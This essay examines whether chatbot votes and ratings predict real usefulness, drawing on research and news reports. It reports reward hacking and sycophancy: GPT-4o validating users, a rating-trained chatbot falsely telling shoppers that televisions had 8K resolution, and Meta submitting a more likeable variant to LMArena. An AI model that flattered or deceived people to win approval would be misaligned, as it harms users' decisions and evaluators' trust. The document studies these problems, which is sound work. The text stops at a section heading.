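*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporting carried by Khaleej Times, adds details from employees. Users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

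On the night of Sunday 27 April, prompted by the public's reaction and its own data, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

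A longer-term measure would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Daily return visits, which take longer to record than a click, also favoured HH. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, almost a quarter of participants came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, so people may keep returning to a chatbot that does them little good.

The episode is strong evidence that users' ratings failed to catch a fault, because OpenAI had those ratings and relied on them when it released the model. The evidence that ratings caused the fault is weaker. OpenAI's judgment that the clicks contributed is credible, because it knows its own training better than any outsider does. But it changed several things at once and has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new reward. The version it restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to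 make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, so the April reward can't have been the only source of the sycophancy.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each launch, and that it can block a release over concerns about a model's behavior even when user trials go well.

### The Llama 4 model that voters liked

A developer can also fit a model to first impressions by making several versions and entering the one that people like best. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 points on LMArena, which put that version in second place. After LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

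LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style control, which corrects for length and layout, moved it only from second place to fifth, so those features probably explain only part of the gap between the two versions. A friendlier tone may also have helped the experimental version. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the gap, because many models had nearly the same score.

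Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta had not explained that the result didn't apply to the model people could download. In the statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena promised to tighten its policies. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

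Meta has not said how it customised the experimental version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it trained the model on votes, wrote new instructions or chose the most popular variant. The case shows that a company can produce a version that wins far more votes than the one it releases. But people who downloaded Maverick got the version that voters liked less, so the case is not evidence that votes made the released model worse.

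The high rank also did not predict how well the model handled long texts. The Decoder reports on a test by the fiction site Fiction.live, in which models answered questions about complicated stories. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%.

### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that before the launch, Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on the main text site and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the text site in the same period. Developers could choose to publish only their best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

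Picking the highest of several scores raises the published result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will have been lucky with their voters. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

expected best score = average score + e_N × σ,

where e_N depends on the number of versions, N. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on σ, which the researchers chose themselves. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

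The two sides were partly describing different things. New votes remove the part of a version's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from real differences between versions. Luck alone would put the best of 50 versions 11 points above average if it had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Suppose the true strengths of 27 versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 12. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 12²) = 13, so the best score will be about 26 points above average. New votes will remove about 4 of those points and leave the other 22.

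LMArena considers the lasting part a benefit, since the site has helped the developer find its best model. That is true if voters prefer that model because it is more useful. But if they prefer it because it flatters them or because its errors are hard to notice, choosing it has the same effect as training on their votes.

The researchers also ran small tests on the real leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the result is only an example of chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, and their margins of error also overlap slightly.

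### Training on Arena data

Developers also receive the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the following month. To see how much training on this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The researchers also scored the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

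| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Because everything else stayed the same, the Arena data must have caused most of the improvement on ArenaHard. The improvement did not carry over to the general knowledge test, though neither test measures a model's usefulness over a long job. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, and that the experiment provides no direct evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. That supports using ArenaHard as a stand-in for the leaderboard with ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

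The copies learned from examples, not from a reward model built on votes. The experiment therefore shows that developers can fit a model to the kind of prompt used on Arena, but it doesn't show that training on votes gives models bad habits.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the site treated developers fairly. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and argued that only some companies knew they could test many versions at once. LMArena replied that any developer could do so if the site had room, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

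### Approval now and regret later

These disputes are about rank, which matters less to users than what happens after they take a chatbot's advice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues looked for harm from following such advice in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations and summarise the patterns.

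The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could *disempower* someone:

- It could distort their beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are plotting against them.
- It could replace their moral judgment, for example by declaring a partner toxic.
- It could take over a personal action, for example by writing a break-up message that they send word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

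To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held whatever the subject.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened:

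| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| A risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgment against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Several described damaged relationships. But most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to give a bad rating.

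The table suggests that people approve of this kind of help until they see what it has done. It doesn't show individuals changing their minds, because the rows describe different conversations and the study did not follow users from one to the next. The low ratings also partly result from the method, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify the last two groups. They could see regret only when a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they probably missed many cases.

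Nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful reply. A person in distress may give a thumbs-up because Claude listened patiently, and might still have given one if Claude had also questioned their story.

The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and the people who gave ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues therefore do not attribute the rise to any particular model or training method.

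The researchers tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral decision for them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the reward model favored disempowering replies, as users seemed to, the share of them among the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew.

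The share hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' preference for the behavior. The AI grader that classified the replies was sometimes inconsistent, and the prompts were artificial, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. On this evidence, users approved of replies that showed the behavior, but Anthropic's reward model made it neither more nor less common. A developer who wanted less of it would therefore have to add a reward for something else.

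## How can later usefulness be measured and rewarded?

Someone who followed a chatbot's advice about a café business could judge that advice much better after a year than on the day. But developers can't wait a year for every rating, and it would be wrong to let people lose their savings on bad advice to produce training data. One alternative is to simulate the consequences of following the advice and then ask for the rating.

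### Ratings after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. When people rate advice on the day, they have to guess how it will turn out, and a chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. Hindsight simulation delays the rating:

1. The chatbot advises a real or simulated user.
2. The user acts on the advice, for example by buying a television.
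3. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts events, works out the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
4. An evaluator looks at the conversation and the result together, and only then gives feedback.
5. Training makes the kind of advice that earned good feedback more likely.

Let s be a possible state of the world after the conversation, and U(s) its expected value to the user. The two kinds of rating then estimate

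immediate value = Σ b(s) U(s) and hindsight value = Σ P(s) U(s),

where b(s) is the probability the user gives to s, and P(s) is the probability the world model gives to it. The chatbot's words can change b. They can't change P if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

In the main experiment, one large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, the world model and the evaluator. The shopper needed a certain feature and had three products to choose from, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scored 0.67.

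After training on immediate ratings, a small chatbot based on Llama 2 7B received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of its customers' purchases was −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight ratings lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average value of purchases to 0.18. Even when the small chatbot's own model served as the world model, the average value was 0.12.

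Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
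| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not show which chatbot was better, but the second ratings, taken immediately after one fact was revealed, showed it clearly.

The shopping task suits the method unusually well because a single fact determines whether the advice was good. Participants also shopped for an assigned feature and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase, that would not have lowered its second rating. A world model for the café would have to predict rents, customers and competitors. For credence qualities, such as whether a legal threat was necessary, the model might have no reliable facts to reveal.

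The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Suppose each week's consequences count only a fraction γ as much as the previous week's. A result by Liang and colleagues implies that a simulation covering n weeks can miss up to γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. If γ is 0.9, a four-week simulation can miss up to 66% of that difference, and a 26-week simulation up to 6%.

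### Rewarding where a conversation leads

Some consequences arrive within the conversation itself. When a request is vague, a question from the chatbot may save the user several corrections later, but a judge who sees only that reply will probably prefer a complete answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward each reply according to the conversation that follows it. For a reply m, the reward is

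MR(m) = the average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation),

where R scores a whole conversation:

R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J.

S measures how well the final result achieves the user's goal, for example whether the code passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty for text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its size. J is an AI judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the conversation was.

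GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in these continuations, with a goal that isn't shown to the chatbot. Running every conversation to its end would cost too much, so the simulation stops after a fixed number of turns. Two turns gave a good balance between results and cost.

Suppose a family asks for a formula to add up its bills, without saying whether to include annual ones. This example ignores J. A chatbot that guesses is right 40% of the time, and the conversation then scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 after the penalty for length. If it guesses wrong, the family's corrections lead to a working formula half the time, and the penalty for the extra text is 0.3, so the average score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Guessing therefore scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 on average. A chatbot that asks first succeeds 90% of the time with a penalty of 0.2, so it averages 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Training on this reward would favour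 asking first.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the original model and with a copy they had simply instructed to ask questions. With simulated users, the best version of the trained model solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 11.0% for the original and 12.5% for the instructed copy.

They also asked 201 paid workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three. Workers using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those using the original. The workers rated the conversation every three turns. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings of the original fell while ratings of the trained model rose, so the trained model's advantage was clearer later in the conversation.

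The workers rated the quality of their own documents as soon as they finished, and nobody reported checking the documents later. The multi-turn reward may not account for the whole improvement, since the original model used for comparison had received none of the extra training. But in simulations of the document task, versions that Wu and colleagues trained on immediate rewards did worse, which suggests that the multi-turn reward did help.

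The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%. Some workers complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Where simulated users go wrong

Both methods rely on a language model to play the user. Developers can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight, but the results will mislead them if real people behave differently.

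Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with 18 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service requests such as returning an order. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five the agent completed the task for a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the same customers, with GPT-4o as the agent in both cases.

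The researchers measured how far the simulation was from reality with

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time.

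Chance may explain part of the first gap. The researchers picked those tasks because the agent had failed all five attempts, but an agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would fail five times in a row about one time in six.

An average can hide such errors. The researchers' choice of tasks fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. The real rate for speakers of Standard American English was 50.6%, but the average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the average error was 20.3 points. A developer relying on the simulation would not have known that the agent served these customers worse.

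The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but 24% of the human ones. Human users had more often misunderstood or left something out. A developer relying on the simulated failures might therefore improve how the agent carries out instructions, when real customers needed more help giving them.

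In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with others. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena were not reliably better at imitating users.

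Simulators were also poor judges of the service. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the conversations were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People also often disagreed with the results of the benchmark's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the benchmark, but people may also have counted a correct refusal as a success or missed an error in the final record, so neither the check nor people's judgment is always right.

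The same pattern appears outside customer service. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven user simulators with 1,000 real conversations on subjects from travel to mental health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user for CollabLLM, wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave more praise.

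A better imitation of a user can make training more effective. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the model that played the user. One copy trained with an ordinary model instructed to act like a person. Another trained with the same model after it had been further trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In tests with 283 people, the first copy beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the second beat it 58% of the time.

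Wu and colleagues got good results with people after using a role-playing simulator, so the method doesn't always fail. Their reward included a known correct result and their participants worked on one kind of task, both of which may have made the simulator's imitation of people less important. Suh and colleagues also measured success by asking people which assistant they preferred, so their study can't show whether the 58% would have held after a week.

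Training a simulator on real messages isn't always enough. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, four models that other researchers had built to imitate people resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models, apparently because they struggled to follow each task's detailed instructions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) points out that averages can conceal this trade-off between sounding natural and staying on task. A simulator can score reasonably on both if half its conversations sound natural and the other half stay on task, even though no single conversation is usable.

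Even recent tests of AI's effect on people depend on simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the user, in conversations of at most six turns. Its developers chose that model after five experts rated how realistic six candidates seemed. A simulated user can help find replies that seem likely to do harm. But it doesn't live with the consequences of those replies, so any regret it expresses is a prediction of what a real person would feel.

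### Counting return visits

Whether people come back is one later result that companies can observe without simulating anyone. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

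That inference is doubtful, because the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had also done well on daily return visits. In the same statement, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness but did not describe a new measure.

An older experiment shows how a developer can deliberately raise retention. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. They trained small reward models on signs of interest that users gave without being asked. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four replies for each turn, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

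The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users and compared it with the chatbot alone. The last column shows the change in the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
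| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would mean that about 13% stayed when the best one was used. The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a developer who chose among the three by conversation length would have picked the wrong one even if the only goal was to keep users.

Irvine and colleagues did not train on retention directly. Measuring it was slow and expensive because they had to keep the same chatbot running for the same people for 30 days. A similar difficulty arises in recommendation systems. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes work on Pinterest, defines an ideal reward based on a user's whole future activity, then replaces it with one based on what the user does soon afterwards.

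When people return to an entertainment app, that may be reasonable evidence that they enjoy it, but more use of a tool can mean that it works badly. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside bad results.

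Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting up the number of searches in a month:

searches = users × (sessions / user) × (searches / session).

A session here ends after 30 minutes without activity. Good results should reduce queries per session, provided people find their answer and don't give up. Good results should also increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments.

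Suppose a chatbot's average user has 10 sessions a month and sends 3 messages in each, or 30 in all. An update causes more misunderstandings, so users send 4 messages a session, or 40 a month. By the next month, some are losing patience and the average falls to 8 sessions. Users still send 32 messages on average, more than before the update, although they are coming back 20% less often.

Counting sessions would catch this problem, but people return to a chatbot for different reasons:

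| Reason for returning | Example | Evidence that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The shopkeeper's weekly orders take less time | Better results than similar people get without the chatbot |
| Habit | Someone asks the chatbot for a phone number that is already in their contacts | Use falls after a reminder of the quicker way, and nothing gets worse |
| Dependence | Someone feels unable to write to a friend without help | Distress without the chatbot, with no lasting gain from using it |
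| Cost of leaving | The chatbot holds all the supplier details | Use falls once a rival can import them |
| Repairs | The family comes back because its formula was wrong | The same task appears in a second session |

One person can have several of these reasons at once, and taking the chatbot away for a week doesn't fully separate benefit from dependence. Someone who has stopped practising a skill may do worse without help than if they had never used the chatbot, which would make the chatbot look more valuable than it is. It is fairer to compare users with people randomly assigned to go without the chatbot from the start.

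A chatbot can also be useful to someone who doesn't come back. If it helps a tenant write an email that gets the boiler fixed, the tenant has no reason to return until another problem comes up.

### A study that starts with a vote

A study could find out what first votes predict by combining an arena battle with a randomised trial. Agent Arena already assigns models at random for whole sessions, and other studies have followed users for weeks, but the missing link is between one person's vote and that person's later results. A suitable design would have six steps:

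1. A participant brings a real task whose result someone else can check, such as a household budget or a letter to a landlord.
2. Two anonymous models answer the first message, and the participant votes.
3. A coin toss, which ignores the vote, decides which of the two models the participant uses for the rest of the task.
4. A week later, the participant looks at the two original replies and votes again.
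5. A specialist who knows neither the model nor the votes checks the finished work and records how long any errors take to fix.
6. The participant sees the specialist's findings and votes a third time.

The third step matters most because if people used the model they voted for, nobody would know how they would have done with the other one. The main result would be the total time from the first message until the work is correct, including the time the specialist spends on repairs.

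Imagine that 60% of participants vote for model A, and that the average times in minutes are:

| | Used A | Used B |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for A | 80 | 74 |
| Voted for B | 90 | 76 |

Across all participants, A takes 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84 minutes and B takes 74.8, so the model that wins the vote is 9.2 minutes slower. But people who used the model they voted for took 78.4 minutes, while those who used the other took 80.4. The votes contain a little information about which model suits whom, even though everyone would have done better with B, and a leaderboard can't separate these two findings.

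The three votes would help explain any change of mind. If people change their votes in the fourth step, it is probably because they used one of the models or saw what happened to the work. If they change them only in the sixth step, they had missed an error. Participants will often recognise that they are using the model they rejected, and disappointment could make them work less carefully or vote against it again. The blind check keeps this disappointment from biasing the judgment of the work, but it doesn't correct for participants putting in less effort.

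**Cost.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ minutes, a study needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the times. If σ is an hour, detecting the 9.2-minute difference between the models would take about 680 people per group. Detecting the two-minute advantage of following one's own vote would take 14,400.

Wu and colleagues paid $10 for conversations that averaged 28 minutes, or about $21 an hour. At that rate, two hours of a participant's time would cost $42. If an hour of checking costs $60, the smaller study would cost about $139,000 and the larger one $2.9 million.

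Researchers could save money by using simulated users to choose which models to test. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using simulators to compare agents broadly and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Running a study for longer is not always a substitute for recruiting more people. At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues found that for several important measures, uncertainty about a change's effect did not shrink as an experiment continued.

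Even a modest dropout rate can change which model looks better. Suppose each model has 100 users and ten leave each group. Of the remaining 90, 63 finish the task correctly with A (70%) and 54 with B (60%). If everyone who left A's group failed and everyone who left B's succeeded, the true rates would be 63% for A and 64% for B. Researchers should therefore pay people to answer the final questions even if they stop using the chatbot, ask to see unfinished work, and count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

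The most informative tasks are often the most private. Wu and colleagues asked their workers to agree to publication, told them to leave out personal details and stick to public topics or fiction, and then scanned the text. Those precautions are sensible for a public dataset, but they would exclude tax returns, medical questions and most letters to landlords. A study of real work could let the specialist see the documents under a duty of confidentiality, give the researchers only the scores and times, and delete the documents afterwards. It would also need a rule for information about people who never agreed to take part, such as the landlord.

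A study that takes three months may report on a model its developer has already withdrawn. Seshadri and colleagues had considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic retired it in October 2025. Researchers would need the developer to keep one version available and unchanged until the last participant finished.

The relationship between votes and results might still hold for later models, though. If first votes predict the quality of finished work well for spreadsheets but badly for legal letters across several pairs of models, that would help evaluators decide how much to trust first votes on the next pair.

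Developers could also look for early signs of later usefulness. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising, describes *surrogate* methods, which use past cases to estimate how short-term signals relate to long-term outcomes. For a chatbot, the signals might be how many corrections a user makes in the first session and how much of the chatbot's draft they keep. After several full studies, a developer could estimate a new model's later usefulness from its first day of use.

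This works only if the early signals capture how models affect the result. If a new model made fewer obvious mistakes but more hidden ones, users would correct it less often, and its predicted usefulness would rise while its work got worse. Training a model to produce good early signals would make this failure more likely, so developers would still need to repeat the full study on some new models.

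## When is a first impression enough?

Even the smaller version of a study that follows people from a first vote to finished work would cost about $139,000 for one pair of models. Giving each of the 427 models on Arena's leaderboard its own group of 680 people would cost about $30 million, and developers would have replaced many of the models before the results came in. Arena ranks the same models using votes from volunteers, so the question is when those votes are good enough.

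### The case for votes

Making the operators' case for Arena in 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues argued that most tests of language models used fixed questions with known answers. Such questions tend to leak into the models' training data, rarely cover open-ended requests, and don't suit some complex tasks that have no agreed right answer. Arena's visitors bring their own questions, so the test keeps getting new ones. When the researchers sorted these prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, coding and medical queries, the largest made up only about 1% of the total.

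A battle is also a well-controlled comparison. Both models answer the same person's question at the same moment, so neither gets an easier task or a more skilled user, and the voter can't favour a famous name. Studies of later results are hard to control this well. The developers in METR's study never did the same task twice, and workers' use of Copilot depended heavily on their employer.

Votes also cover things that a narrower measure misses. Arena argues that a fact-check can show whether a reply is true, but not whether it answers the user's question.

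Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and that prompts typed into a chat site may not resemble those people use in specialised work.

### Voters and experts

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two much weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same replies without seeing the models' names. They were told to check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

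Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers blamed the gap mostly on voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Two people who each pick it 85% of the time will agree on about 75% of battles even if they choose at random which ones to give it. The last column below applies this calculation to the published win rates, leaving ties aside:

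| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and each expert | 73% and 78% | 75% and 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and each expert | 74% and 83% | 67% and 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama, voters and experts agreed about as often as expected by chance, but both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall. It won 81% of the battles when judged by voters, and 87% and 89% when judged by the experts. A leaderboard ranks models by their overall results, so it can be right even when many individual votes are careless.

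First-impression votes work less well when two models are close. Suppose a fifth of voters skim the replies and pick model A, which writes longer answers, 70% of the time. If the other voters, who read carefully, prefer model B in 88% of battles, B's overall share is 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 30, or about 76%, and it wins easily. But if they prefer B in only 52% of battles, the same proportion of careless votes lowers its share to about 48%, and A ranks higher.

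### Votes and capability tests

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French site Compar:IA's ranking with seven capability tests that don't use votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions. The table gives rank correlations, before and after a correction for formatting:

| Test | Models compared | Raw ranking | Corrected for formatting |
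|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 |

The first two correlations are fairly high for a ranking based on people's reactions to everyday questions. Nearly nine in ten of those reactions came after a single turn. The lower correlations are based on too few models to show that votes are a worse guide to programming than to science. Correcting for formatting did not raise any of the seven correlations, although every change was within the margin of error.

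A buyer usually wants to choose among the best few models, and a high correlation across the whole field is little help with that. Rank correlation depends on the gaps between two rankings, d, and the number of models, n:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If two rankings of 38 models are identical except that one reverses the top five, their correlation is still 0.996. The ranks of those five models differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so Σd² is 40.

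The best models are also close together in ability, so other influences on votes have more room to change their order. If r is the correlation across all models, and the top group varies in capability only a fraction u as much as the whole field, the correlation within the top group is roughly

ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²).

This assumes that the other influences on votes vary as much among the top models as elsewhere. With r = 0.72 and u = ¼, the correlation drops to 0.25. If the scores follow bell curves, votes and tests would rank about 76% of all pairs of models in the same order, but only 58% of pairs within the top group, where guessing would get 50%.

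On Compar:IA's live leaderboard of July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th on raw votes and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th, although Pro scored higher on the Epoch index (155 to Flash's 140). Style control moved Flash to 12th and Pro to 27th, so Flash still ranked higher.

Voters can be right even when their votes differ from the results of a capability test. A model can answer hard science questions and still write a stiff email, and a tenant who wants an email has good reason to care more about the writing. Like first-impression votes, capability tests also don't measure how useful a model is over a month of someone's work.

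### How much real use is one exchange

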